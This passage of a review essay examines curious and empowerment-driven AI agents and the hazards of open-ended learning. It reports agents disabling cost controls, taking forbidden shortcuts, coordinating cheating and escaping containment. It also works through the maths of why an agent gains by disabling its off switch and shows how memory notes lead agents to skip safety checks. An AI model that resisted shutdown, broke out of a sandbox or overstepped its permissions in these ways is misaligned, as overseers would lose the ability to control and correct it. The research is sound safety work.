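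In an appendix, Cloos and colleagues describe five more runs of Opus 4.7 without SOUL.md. They also cut their own instructions to little more than the location of the agent's folder and how to find the island's commands. After 30 hours, they saw no clear difference in the agents' range of activities. The description of a curious character therefore doesn't seem to have been necessary for this model to take up that range of activities. But the evidence comes from only five runs, and it doesn't cover learning, because all the agents in the tests of learning had the file.

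The agents in those five runs still received other encouragement. The blank notebook came with advice to record techniques and to note what would confirm or refute each hypothesis. Whenever an agent stopped, it received an automatic message: "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do." Without the hourly resets, agents became less active after a few hours and often got stuck in idle loops.

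That counts against the view that the agents had a lasting drive of their own. It isn't decisive, because language models can also lose track of what they are doing when their working memory fills up, whatever their motivation. Researchers could separate these explanations by keeping the resets and removing the message. An agent that stopped after ten minutes each time would look much less curious than one that used the whole hour.

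The choice of model made more difference than SOUL.md. Cloos and colleagues ran five agents with GPT-5.5 and five with Kimi K2.6, all with the full instructions. Only one GPT-5.5 agent reported building a tower, no Kimi agent reported laying out a pattern, and only one of the ten reported reaching the Spire. The GPT-5.5 agents spent more time resting or working on their files. A search for episodes of play found an average of 38 per Opus 4.7 agent, 22 per Kimi agent and 15 per GPT-5.5 agent. The software may explain part of the difference, because each model ran in a different coding assistant. Still, a description of a curious character did not produce the same behaviour in every model.

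### Other models with nothing to do

In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) instructed an agent to invent its own tasks. The agent ran on Qwen3-4B, a small model, and could read and write files. They also gave it what they call "programmed curiosity", an instruction to explore its surroundings and record what it found. Without this instruction, the agent didn't look through the files around it, but with it, the agent often got stuck rereading the same files.

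When the agent chose its own tasks, it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker and several programs that test whether a number is a perfect square. Nachkov and colleagues point out that these are common exercises in training data. The agent also repeated tasks because it forgot to record that it had done them. Asking it to store each task with its action and outcome gave the most varied results, so poor record-keeping explained some of what looked like a lack of curiosity. When a user asked for more novel tasks, the agent produced them on the next run but didn't save the advice, and the effect soon wore off.

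In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave ten mostly small or older models a folder of invented public-service records, such as hospital staffing tables or budget proposals. The prompts let the agents choose what to do, for example "Do what you want." The agent read the records in 97 per cent of 1,800 such runs, but it produced something or chose itself a task in only 19 per cent. In 80 per cent, it wrote no file and continued until the time or turn limit. When explicitly asked for a summary, the agents produced something 86 per cent of the time.

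Across all the runs, the agents spent more than a quarter of their turns rereading files they had already seen, which makes their reading a less convincing sign of curiosity. In about a third of the free runs, the agent stated that it needed an instruction, but it had no way to ask for one. These models had learned to be assistants, so they may simply have been waiting for a request. Kozachek and Srivastava also found bigger differences between models than between prompts. Gemma 3 12B never produced anything in the free runs, while Apertus 8B produced something in 90 per cent of them, although over half of its runs ended with only empty or generic files.

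More capable models were busier in an earlier experiment. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six leading models three times each, for ten rounds per run, with only a memory and a way to message a human operator. Every GPT-5 and o3 run turned into projects. One agent designed a search algorithm based on ants that leave warning scents. Every Claude Opus 4.1 run turned into philosophical reflection on the model's own nature. Szeider thinks these habits probably come from training data and design. The prompt called the agents "designed for continuous exploration" and required them to choose what to explore, so the experiment is better evidence of which subjects each model prefers than of whether it would explore unprompted.

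### Seeking information for a purpose

An agent may do little with free time because it lacks the inclination to investigate or because it lacks the ability. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured the ability separately by giving models a clear goal. Its eight tasks were AI research problems, such as choosing training data for a language model. The model under test designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent ran them. Each attempt had up to 40 hours on one H100, a specialised AI chip.

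They measured how efficiently a model used this time by

$$M = \frac{C_{\text{expert}}}{C_{\text{model}}},$$

where each $C$ is the computing time needed to reach the same score. If the expert needs 20 hours and the model needs 10, then $M=2$. The expert's time comes from the best human attempt at each task, out of at least two by a group of 24 researchers. $M$ rose from 0.03 for GPT-4, released in 2023, to 2.3 for Claude Opus 5.5 in 2026, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Since December 2025 it has doubled about every three months.

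Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that this skill may have improved as a by-product of general ability, without direct training. This supports the view that information seeking can be a learned skill that a model uses because the information helps it reach a goal. However, an undisclosed curiosity bonus could have contributed.

Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result, whereas the strongest human researchers first measured how much results varied by chance and then ignored any improvement smaller than that. When the experimenters hid the scoring method on four tasks, two models became roughly half as efficient, although with so few tasks this could be chance. Both models responded by building their own tests in almost every run, which suggests that they could look for a measure of progress when nobody supplied one.

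The researchers examined 540 submissions by models and found no component that was new to the scientific literature. The human experts' final submissions contained none either, so the tasks may have offered little reason to invent one.

Open-ended learning also depends on choosing problems worth solving, which TasteVal doesn't test. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for people and 50 per cent for guessing. This measures agreement with experts' preferences, not which project would have taught us more. Even so, the result suggests that models are better at investigating a question than at choosing one.

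### Drive, imitation or instruction

One possible explanation for what the agents did on the island is that they were following instructions. The message asking them to continue was an instruction, but it didn't mention experiments or bowling, and GPT-5.5 did much less after receiving the same message.

They may also have been imitating people. Opus 4.7 learned from text in which people explore, play and test their ideas, and it may have been continuing the story of a curious castaway. The sports and constellations fit this explanation well, as does the stone heart that one agent built in memory of a ring it had thrown into the sea. Cloos and colleagues argue that memorised examples can't be the whole explanation, because the agents gained useful knowledge of a world they had never seen. They are right about memorised examples, but a model can also imitate a method of investigating. Lampinen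 and colleagues trained agents to copy an expert's experiments, and those agents made discoveries in new situations with no reward for curiosity.

Imitation and intrinsic motivation may be compatible. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) argues that agents can develop new goals from experience. On this view, an interest that came from human text could still belong to the model, much as a child can pick up a love of chess from a parent. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* separates the creativity of a product from the process behind it, which includes the creator's motivation. A similar distinction applies to the island experiment, where the agents behaved as if they were curious, but Cloos and colleagues didn't try to identify the mechanism responsible.

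Researchers could still learn more from agents' behaviour than they have so far. An intrinsic motivation should operate whatever the task, so they could give an agent a paid job and put a strange machine nearby that doesn't affect the pay. They could then see whether the agent gives up some pay to find out how the machine works, as monkeys give up juice for information they can't use. They could also add a machine that behaves at random and see whether the agent loses interest in it. Running the test with prompts that describe a curious, a neutral and an incurious character would show how much the tendency depends on the role.

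Until someone does this, the most cautious description of the island agents is that training gave Opus 4.7 a disposition to explore when it has nothing else to do. If nobody deliberately trained it to be curious, that disposition would have emerged from training for something else. This would weaken the case for adding a curiosity reward, but not the case that open-ended learning needs some form of curiosity.

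### How much thirty hours can show

Thirty hours is long enough to see that an agent doesn't immediately repeat itself, but too short to show that it would never run out of things to learn. The researchers also measured variety using a fixed list of activities, so the number of different labels an agent could earn was bound to level off even if it kept learning.

Some agents' behaviour also became less varied in a more important way. Agent 9 spent most of its second 15 hours using the same cubes, rock and ring to make a different pattern on the ground every hour. An agent could keep making new patterns like this for years without learning much.

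Other agents were still making discoveries late in the 30 hours. The six that worked out how jumping affects a throw did so in hours 5, 5, 6, 13, 13 and 23. Cloos and colleagues report test results only for agents with no experience and agents with 30 hours of it, so we can't tell whether the agents' skills were still improving at the end. Testing them every five hours would make this much clearer.

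In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran six language-model agents on the internet for about twelve weeks and report a shift from reacting to events towards spontaneous activity. But the researchers had removed default instructions that discouraged the agents from acting unless someone addressed them. Each agent also had a budget and counted as dead if the money ran out, which gave it a practical reason to stay active. People repaired faults and added tools, often at the agents' request. The experiment shows that such agents can stay active for months with help, but it doesn't isolate curiosity as the cause.

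An agent that learns only by writing notes can also stop itself from learning. Agent 12, which drew all the pictures, had recorded as "verified" that jumping was useless for climbing, and it advised its future self not to waste time trying. It reread this advice every hour. It never got onto a raised platform during its 30 hours or in the later tests.

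## The hazards each drive could add

Agent 12's bad advice to itself did no harm on a simulated island made of cubes. A drive that pushes an agent to try things could do more damage, especially if the agent controls machinery or can reach other people's computers. So far, most of the evidence on these hazards comes from small simulated worlds, where an agent that dies starts again.

### Dangerous experiments

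A curious agent has a reason to try an action whenever it doesn't know the result. Suppose a robot finds an unlabelled valve and thinks it equally likely to have any of four effects, one of which is a flood. Turning the valve would give the robot 2 bits of information. If information gain is its only reward, the flood matters only if it would stop the robot from learning more. If the designer adds a penalty of 4 for a flood, the expected penalty is 1, and the robot will still turn the valve if the reward for each bit is more than 0.5.

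Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu measured this kind of risk in *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025). Their agents had no task and explored a grid with walls, slippery ice and lava that killed them. Over 10,000 steps, the agent rewarded for information gain discovered the most places. But it kept trying to predict where it would slide on the ice, and often slid into the lava. An agent rewarded for empowerment stayed where it started and never died. An agent rewarded for the sum of the two explored most of the grid and made more discoveries per death than the one rewarded for information gain alone.

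In theory, an agent rewarded for information should stop seeking out the ice once it has learned the odds of slipping. Mantiuk and colleagues found that in practice such agents often confuse uncertainty they can reduce with uncertainty they can't. In a second experiment, where the agent learned its own model of the world from images, the information reward kept it watching walls that moved at random. Combining the rewards also helped less than in the first experiment.

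Ordinary learners take dangerous risks too. Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* that reinforcement learning typically needs extensive exploration, which can be catastrophic in some settings. The lava experiment compared intrinsic rewards only with one another, so it shows that some are riskier than others, but not how much risk they add to an ordinary reward.

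### Stimulation in place of useful work

A curious agent may also neglect something important because something else is more stimulating. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, imagine a machine with an alarm that will either ring once, after an unknown delay, or never ring. When the machine starts, the agent makes a permanent choice between inspecting the machine and playing with its display. Inspecting the machine reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but leaves the display blank. If the agent plays instead, the display shows digits that the agent controls and colours that change at random. The agent already knows how the display works, so playing teaches it nothing.

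Viteri and colleagues proved that an agent that perfectly maximised any of several intrinsic rewards would choose to play. A bonus for rarely seen observations favours playing over any period of at least 64 steps. Two prediction-based rewards favour it at every discount rate. Empowerment also favours it, because controlling the digits is worth an average of half a bit per step, while the blank display offers no control. An agent that skips the inspection can never rule out an alarm, no matter how long the silence lasts.

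This is a mathematical result about a machine designed to expose the problem, so we can't infer from it how often trained agents behave this way. Rewarding the agent for its total information gain, without discounting, can also help. If there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent considers them all possible, a policy that explores strictly better always gets more of this reward.

The distraction can persist when the agent has a task. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 paper on exploration bonuses, warns that a lasting intrinsic reward may bias an agent away from the best policy for its task. For example, a robot might receive a reward of 1 per step for tidying and a curiosity reward, equal to its prediction error, of 0.9 per step for watching television static. If the designer gives curiosity a weight of 0.5, watching static adds only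 0.45 per step and the robot tidies, but a weight of 2 raises that to 1.8 and the robot watches static instead. The designer can reduce the weight over time, but if the robot needs curiosity to keep learning, reducing the weight to zero would also end the open-ended learning.

### Unforeseen behaviour and competing goals

Novelty rewards favour behaviour that an agent hasn't tried, which its designers are less likely to have tested. According to *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, the most radical kind of creativity requires actions that break norms. A novelty reward doesn't distinguish between breaking a convention to make a better design and breaking a safety rule. For example, a robot that has stacked plates in every tidy arrangement could earn more reward by dropping one.

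The direct evidence for this hazard is weak. When Mantiuk and colleagues tested novelty in the agent that learned its own model, it showed the least variety in its actions and observations. Its internal descriptions kept changing as it learned, so familiar situations counted as new. Ordinary rewards can also produce unexpected behaviour, as when the hide-and-seek players learned to surf on boxes. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) describes an agent that was rewarded for reducing the number of visibly dry tomatoes. The agent put a bucket over its head and stopped watering them. To measure what novelty adds, researchers would have to count harmful surprises with and without it.

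An agent that sets its own goals can also spend time, energy and materials on things nobody wanted. A household robot might tidy a shelf and then practise throwing the objects on it. In the closest measured example from the robot experiments, a mild one, Tinker and colleagues' curious robots knocked objects over when no command called for it, although they also learned their commands faster.

Even an agent with no mechanism for choosing goals can acquire unwanted ones. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys but also came to treat the keys as valuable in themselves. In places with many keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Designers can reduce conflicts by restricting the goals an agent may choose, as engineers did for the joystick robot. But if open-ended learning requires new kinds of goals, designers can't check all of them in advance.

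### Empowerment and the off switch

Empowerment raises a more specific worry, because an agent loses control of the world when someone switches it off. Suppose an agent can reliably reach any of four distinguishable states while it is running, but only one when it is off. Its empowerment is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits while running and $\log_2 1 = 0$ bits when off. Maximising empowerment therefore favours staying on, even though the agent gets no reward for survival.

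How strongly it favours this depends on how far ahead the agent looks. If it earns 2 bits at every step and discounts by $\gamma=0.99$, running forever is worth

$$\frac{2}{1-0.99} = 200\text{ bits}.$$

If an operator has a 1 per cent chance of permanently switching it off at each step, the value falls to

$$\frac{2}{1-0.99\times0.99} \approx 100\text{ bits}.$$

Disabling the switch would therefore be worth about 100 bits. With $\gamma=0.5$, it would be worth only about 0.04 bits.

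The agent can act on this incentive only if it understands what the switch does and can interfere with it. It would lose much less if it expected the operator to turn it back on soon. If the agent controlled the switch itself, the switch could even increase its empowerment, because being off would be a fifth outcome it could choose, and $\log_2 5$ is about 2.3 bits. The agent would then benefit from keeping the switch within reach but not from using it.

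Curiosity can give an agent a similar reason to stay on. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, a 2026 paper, cites Burda and colleagues' game-playing agents as experimental support for the idea that AI may resist being switched off. But those agents avoided dying in games such as Breakout because it sent them back to a start that had become predictable. If dying had led to an unfamiliar level, the same reward would have encouraged them to die. The result shows that curious agents may avoid interruptions that lead somewhere predictable, which isn't quite the same as valuing survival.

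The empowerment agent's avoidance of lava fits the off-switch calculation better. But Mantiuk and colleagues found that it stayed safe by doing very little, and it didn't gather resources or take control of anything. Its reward covered only the next step. The version that learned its own model did explore its starting room, and it moved more in worlds that changed at random, where it had to keep moving to maintain its influence.

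*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, a 2025 theoretical paper, makes the more worrying prediction that an agent with an empowerment bonus will prefer situations that give it a lot of control, because these offer more chances to discover useful strategies. An agent could then seek power because of a built-in drive, as well as for some other purpose. The lava experiment supports the claim that agents prefer to stay in control, but not the prediction that they will try to gain more control.

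### Power as a means to other goals

An agent may seek power without any drive to do so, because power is useful for many goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, made this idea precise. They define the power of a state $s$ as

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V_R^*(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big].$$

Here $R$ is a possible reward function and $V_R^*$ is the total discounted reward the agent would get by acting as well as possible. Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves out the reward for the agent's current state, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average per step. Power therefore measures how well the agent could do, on average, across many possible goals.

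Suppose the agent with four running states and one off state can stay in any running state indefinitely. If each state has a random reward between 0 and 1, the best of the four running states has an expected reward of 4/5, compared with 1/2 for the off state. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the agent's power approaches 4/5 while it is running and 1/2 when it is off. Empowerment is also higher while the agent is running, but it depends on how many outcomes the agent can choose between, regardless of what they might be worth.

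To say which behaviour is best for "most" goals, Turner and colleagues rearrange the rewards among the states. Suppose one of the five states has a reward of 1 and the others have none. In four of the five possible arrangements, the agent gets the highest average reward by staying on. More generally, they proved that if there are other states where the agent could remain, then for any reward function, avoiding permanent shutdown is at least as good as accepting it in at least half of the arrangements.

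The theorem covers optimal policies in worlds with a finite number of states that the agent can fully observe. The shutdown result also assumes that the agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited future. If it cared only about the next step, and could reach just one running state in that step, switching off would be optimal under as many arrangements of rewards as continuing. More power isn't always better, and in one of the researchers' examples, with random rewards, the action leading to more power is optimal only a third of the time.

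Thorstad makes three objections to using the theorem as evidence that AI will disempower humanity:

1. Avoiding shutdown is very different from taking control of humanity. Power here means being well placed to achieve one's goals, and those goals could include helping people.
2. A designer could replace the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can never leave. The theorem would then favour entering Dreamland for most arrangements of rewards. If a sensible agent wouldn't care about the number of states in Dreamland, it is unclear why that number should matter anywhere else.
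3. Most arrangements of an agent's rewards might favour avoiding shutdown, but training doesn't pick an arrangement at random. Listing more ways to harm an old woman doesn't make a decent person any more likely to harm her.

The third objection is the strongest reason not to apply the theorem directly to trained systems, because designers choose rewards and training data to get particular behaviour. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that their results don't prove that superintelligent AI would seek power. But the results do show why a designer can't assume that a reward unrelated to power will make an agent indifferent to it.

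These objections have less force against a built-in empowerment drive. Such a drive makes the number of outcomes the agent can choose between part of its reward, so nobody has to guess whether the agent will care about it. If Dreamland let the agent choose among 1,024 distinguishable states at each step, it would offer 10 bits of empowerment, compared with 2 bits outside. An agent that maximised empowerment would enter Dreamland and stay. That might be harmless in Dreamland, but the same agent would prefer controlling a power station to controlling a toy if the power station offered more outcomes.

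### Evidence from trained agents

In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained two types of assistant to help a simulated user in a small grid that also contained a bystander. One type tried to increase the user's control (empowerment), while the other inferred the user's goal and helped with that. The table shows how often the bystander ended up with less control than if the assistant had acted at random. Each row covers 100 layouts.

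| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Helping with the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The differences in the first two rows could be due to chance, but the others are too large. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander to stop them from interfering with the user. The other assistant had less reason to do so, because its calculations assumed that the bystander would move at random. These assistants sought control for a user, not for themselves, so the experiment doesn't test whether an empowerment drive makes an agent seek power. It does show that pursuing an ordinary goal can take more control away from other people than pursuing empowerment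 on someone's behalf.

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tested ten language models on seven workplace tasks. In one, the agent had to save the progress of an AI training run before a cost control stopped the run. The agent could save a copy or ask for more time, but it could also disable the control. Other tasks offered shortcuts such as taking another team's credits. Most versions of the tasks prohibited the shortcut.

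The agents took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1 per cent), and two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of these cases. When Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues blocked the permitted way to finish the task, the rate rose by 15.7 percentage points. Telling the agents that success was critical had no comparable effect. This pattern fits the view that the agents were using control as a means to an end, although the researchers caution that an action alone doesn't show what caused it.

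A much more serious incident occurred in tests at OpenAI, where the tasks were also impossible to complete legitimately, because of a mistake. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, investigated it in August 2026. More than 1,200 agents set up an unauthorised message board to coordinate cheating, and hundreds broke out of their containment. Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote the investigation, said the agents also worked to get better internet access because it might be useful to them in general. Their prompts hadn't asked for this. An assigned task can therefore lead agents to seek capabilities well beyond those it clearly requires.

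### Leaving the drives out

Removing built-in drives would therefore not remove these hazards, but it could limit when they arise. Suppose a robot's only reward is for delivering one parcel. It has a reason to avoid being switched off until it delivers the parcel, but not afterwards. If it also receives an empowerment reward of 2 bits per step, it still has a reason to stay on after the delivery.

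A built-in drive can also undermine an agent's reasons for accepting human control. *The Off-Switch Game*, a 2016 analysis of shutdown, describes a robot that tries to serve a person's aims but isn't sure what they are. Suppose the robot's plan has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Going ahead regardless has an expected value of 2. If the person knows whether the plan is good and will switch the robot off to stop a bad one, leaving the switch working has an expected value of 6, so the robot does better by leaving the person in charge.

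Now suppose the designer adds an empowerment reward that makes staying on worth another 20. Disabling the switch is then worth $2+20=22$, while leaving it alone is worth $6+0.6\times20=18$. The robot gives the person's aims the same weight as before, but it now does better by disabling the switch.

An agent can also learn to do tasks well without preferring to run for longer. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes agents that Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained in small grid worlds where pressing a button extended the game. Training rewarded the agents for being neutral between short and long games, and they came close to the best possible scores for both neutrality and usefulness. An empowerment reward at every step would work against this neutrality, because a longer game would earn more total reward.

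The difference between built-in and instrumental drives becomes smaller when the tasks never end. A far-sighted reward maximiser with an endless supply of suitable tasks might not need curiosity to keep learning, but it would always have another task to finish and so another reason to stay switched on. It would still be willing to give up control when a task required it. If its next task were to hand its keys to a colleague, it would earn a reward for doing so. An agent with an empowerment drive would earn that reward too, but it would lose some of the reward it got from having the keys.

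## Keeping continually learning systems within human purposes

An operator can test whether an agent gives up its access on request, but the result describes the agent only at the time of the test. An agent with fixed weights and no stored notes should respond in much the same way a month later, but one that keeps learning may by then have different skills, habits and goals.

### Drift after the test

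Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, put this problem into symbols. Let $R_t(A)$ be the harm that an observer expects from an output $A$, given everything the observer has seen by time $t$, and let $\epsilon$ be the highest acceptable level. A safety certificate issued at time $t$ fails if an early output is acceptable and a later one isn't:

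$$R_t(A_{t'})\le\epsilon \quad\text{but}\quad R_t(A_{t^*})>\epsilon, \qquad t<t'<t^*.$$

The formula covers only failures that the observer could already recognise at time $t$. It is harder to deal with later outputs so unfamiliar that the observer underestimates their risk.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested the safety of models that had used the Absolute Zero method to train on puzzles they had created themselves. Every model had become less safe, although the puzzles contained nothing explicitly harmful. In a more detailed test, safety declined gradually over 200 training steps. Comparing these models with others trained on puzzles written by people would show whether choosing their own tasks contributed to the decline, or whether any further training has this effect.

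An agent's behaviour can change even when its weights don't. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent write down strategies from three rounds of software repairs. When it could read those notes, it refused 54.4 per cent of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4 per cent. In another experiment, a simulated customer service agent passed regular safety checks until round 60, when its safety suddenly collapsed. It had recently given a refund for an unreasonable request, received a high rating and concluded that refunds earn high ratings.

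Even a correct lesson can cause harm if an agent applies it too widely. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) had users tell agents to stop asking for confirmation during minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. The agents wrote notes about this, and the researchers loaded the notes into new sessions with much higher stakes. In one session, an agent sent a simulated payment run of $1.2 million to an unverified account.

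Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted without the necessary check in 66 to 81 per cent of cases when it had its own notes, depending on the type of task, and in less than 1 per cent when it did not. In one note, it wrote that the user "Does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions", and mentioned deletions only as an example. A judge rated 93 per cent of 599 such notes as broader than the original instruction.

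Better note-taking would solve only part of the problem. When Liang and colleagues replaced the notes with full transcripts, which preserved the original context, Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 still acted unsafely in 10 to 60 per cent of cases. The researchers designed the conversations and later tasks to expose this failure, so the rates don't measure how often it happens in ordinary use.

The agents in these memory experiments were doing jobs that people had given them, so leaving out a curiosity drive wouldn't prevent this kind of drift. But a curious agent's drift may be harder to foresee, because the agent also chooses what it experiences. Some agents can even change their own instructions. Sheth and colleagues describe a report that an agent running on the open-source system OpenClaw scheduled a nightly job to add instructions to its SOUL.md file. Its user noticed the change in its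 behaviour two weeks later. The island agents had a file with the same name, but they had instructions not to edit it.

Simple fixes have helped, but not enough. When Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decision, its refusal rate rose from 54.4 to 66.9 per cent. Extra safety training after Absolute Zero raised one model's rate of safe answers from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, which was still below its rate before Absolute Zero training.

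Another approach is to check memories as the agent retrieves them. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) describes a detector that caught 97.0 and 98.4 per cent of the risky cases in two tests before the agent responded. Those figures don't include false alarms, which matter because a detector that flagged every case would catch 100 per cent of the risky ones.

### Whether creativity conflicts with control

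Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, argue that open-ended systems are especially hard to control because designers influence their products only indirectly. A designer can reward an image classifier for accuracy, but one who hopes that intelligence will evolve in a simulated world may reward only survival and reproduction, which leaves the goals of any intelligent agents largely to chance.

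Ecoffet and colleagues use human evolution as their main example. Natural selection favoured reproduction, but people now use contraception and spend their time on art, friendship and science. Ecoffet and colleagues think that much of what is valuable in human life depends on this freedom from evolution's "goal". The same freedom in an AI system could produce something valuable or dangerous, and a designer who prevented the dangerous outcomes might also prevent the valuable ones.

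Attempts to steer evolution have had mixed results. Breeders turned wolves into friendly dogs and made foxes tame within 30 generations. But cane toads released in Australia to control a pest devastated local ecosystems and had no effect on the pest. Ecoffet and colleagues make few firm recommendations, but they suggest studying, while the stakes are still low, how far designers can steer open-ended systems.

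Sheth and colleagues make the stronger claim that speed, novelty and safety form an "impossible triangle", in which improving any two makes the third worse. Their example is OpenClaw, which reportedly gained over 300,000 users within 60 days, while its library of add-on skills grew past 5,400. A security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in the library. This illustrates growth outpacing safety work, but it doesn't establish that the trade-off is unavoidable. A faster and more accurate simulator, for instance, might let a designer test more new ideas in less time and reject more of the dangerous ones.

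They also argue that open-ended systems are unpredictable by definition, since novelty means that some later output will always be harder to predict. But in the definition they borrow from Hughes and colleagues, this applies only to an observer who has stopped learning. The definition also requires that the output be learnable by an observer who keeps watching. Open-endedness is therefore a reason not to rely on a single test, but it doesn't settle whether an overseer who keeps watching can keep up with the system.

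Unpredictable behaviour isn't necessarily dangerous. AlphaZero found moves that surprised grandmasters, but it could only move pieces on a board. Designers could therefore confine novelty to domains where mistakes do little harm. Sheth and colleagues accept this and suggest allowing freer exploration in art and games than in robotics or medicine.

A learner can carry lessons from one domain to another, so restricting where an agent explores may not be enough unless the designer also controls what it learns there. The agents in the memory experiments received permission to skip confirmation only during coding chores, but they were about as likely to act unsafely in everyday tasks as in coding.

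### Exploring only in simulation

Designers have several ways to keep the benefits of exploration while limiting its risks. Few have had a serious test on a capable system.

| Safeguard | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Exploring only in simulation | Capable language models have explored a sandbox, but its effect on their later safety is unclear |
| Removing curiosity before deployment | Simulated agents have kept learning after losing an exploration reward, but this wasn't a safety test |
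| Limiting possible goals | Common in simple robots, but mostly a proposal for open-ended language-model agents |
| Deriving drives from people's purposes | Three tabletop tasks and a small robot experiment |
| Maximising people's empowerment | A small language model that helps with coding, and simulated grids |
| Letting people choose the questions | A proposal for how to use future predictors |

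*Is this machine playing?* proposes "safe playgrounds", where agents can explore freely before they start work. The MIT researchers warn that self-direction can conflict with following instructions, and that training an agent only to play could make it harder to control. They argue that a robot should be free to improvise in a playground but not in a factory. On their own island, they kept agents off the internet and recorded everything the agents did.

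After 30 hours of free play, the island agents still worked on the goals they received. But the tests never made them choose between an instruction and something they would rather do. A better test would give them a dull task next to an unexplored part of the island and compare how often experienced and new agents left the task.

The main drawback of a simulation is that it never quite matches the real world. A robot may learn to push objects hard because nothing in its simulator breaks. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest looking for such problems by training agents in a crude simulator and testing them in a more accurate one. This costs less than building a physical copy of every simulated obstacle course, but it can't reveal mistakes that both simulators share.

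A sandbox may also fail to contain a capable agent, as the breakouts at OpenAI showed. And if the agent is allowed to learn only in simulation, someone has to update the simulation whenever the world changes.

### Removing curiosity or restricting its goals

A designer could instead use curiosity during training and then remove it by setting $\beta$, the weight on the intrinsic reward, to zero. Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues describe a similar division in *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots* (2024). A robot first explores freely, then carries out tasks drawn from everything a user might ask for in that environment. Its average score on those tasks measures how useful its exploration was. The score doesn't account for any damage the robot did while exploring, so it would still need to explore somewhere safe.

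Removing a reward doesn't immediately remove the habits it produced. A robot that has learned to open every cupboard may keep doing so, particularly if this doesn't interfere with its work. Stooke and colleagues used an exploration reward for only the first two generations of their XLand agents, yet agents in the final generation still seemed to experiment. They may have learned the habit by imitating earlier generations or from ordinary rewards. Researchers could help separate these explanations by training agents with and without a curiosity reward, removing it, and then counting how often each group abandoned a task to investigate something.

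The larger drawback is that the robot may stop learning anything beyond its assigned tasks. If the designer also freezes its weights and clears its memory, the safety tests remain informative, but the robot cannot learn anything after deployment.

A less drastic safeguard is to restrict the goals an agent can set. Sheth and colleagues suggest allowing only behaviour within a certain distance of behaviour known to be safe, or having a language model judge the risk of each new goal. Hughes and colleagues suggest borrowing methods that keep reinforcement learning agents away from dangerous actions or penalise them for large side effects.

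Suppose an agent may try a new behaviour only if it differs from a known safe one by at most 0.1 on some scale. If the list of safe behaviours never grows, the agent will eventually run out of new things to do. If each accepted behaviour joins the list, the agent can move a distance of 10 in 100 steps and end up doing something that nobody would have approved at the start.

Ecoffet and colleagues propose a direct test of whether a search can avoid known dangers. The designer would give a MAP-Elites search a list of desirable kinds of solution and a list of forbidden kinds. The search would have to find good solutions of every desirable kind without ever producing a good solution of a forbidden kind. The test would provide useful evidence, but someone still has to write the forbidden list, and an open-ended system may find dangers that aren't on it.

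### Drives based on people's purposes

A designer can direct curiosity towards knowledge that people want, as well as ruling some goals out. Baldassarre and colleagues worry that a curious household robot might search a personal bag, break fragile objects or enter a forbidden room. Even a harmless robot might spend months learning things that are no use to its owner.

One proposal distinguishes a purpose, which is what people want, from the robot's internal version of it. The internal version is a "need" if the designer builds it in, such as keeping the battery charged or learning about fruit. A "mission" is one the robot learns from a user, such as having the fruit sorted into containers. The robot then works out which goals would fulfil the mission in its current surroundings. With apples and pears on a table, for example, it might aim to put each kind in its own bowl.

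Cerdas-Vargas, Romero and Duro (2026), in *From Language to Drives*, use language models to turn spoken or written requests into such missions:

1. A language model asks the user questions until the user agrees that it has understood the request.
2. A second model divides the purpose into missions and gives each a weight.
3. A third model writes a drive for each mission, a formula that is zero when the robot has achieved it and grows as the robot gets further away.

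Suppose the user wants a red apple on the right side of a table, where the horizontal position $x$ is above 0.5. One drive is

$$d = \max(0,\,0.5-x).$$

When the apple is at 0.2, the drive is 0.3. The drive falls to zero as the apple reaches 0.5, so the robot has an incentive to move the apple there and then stop.

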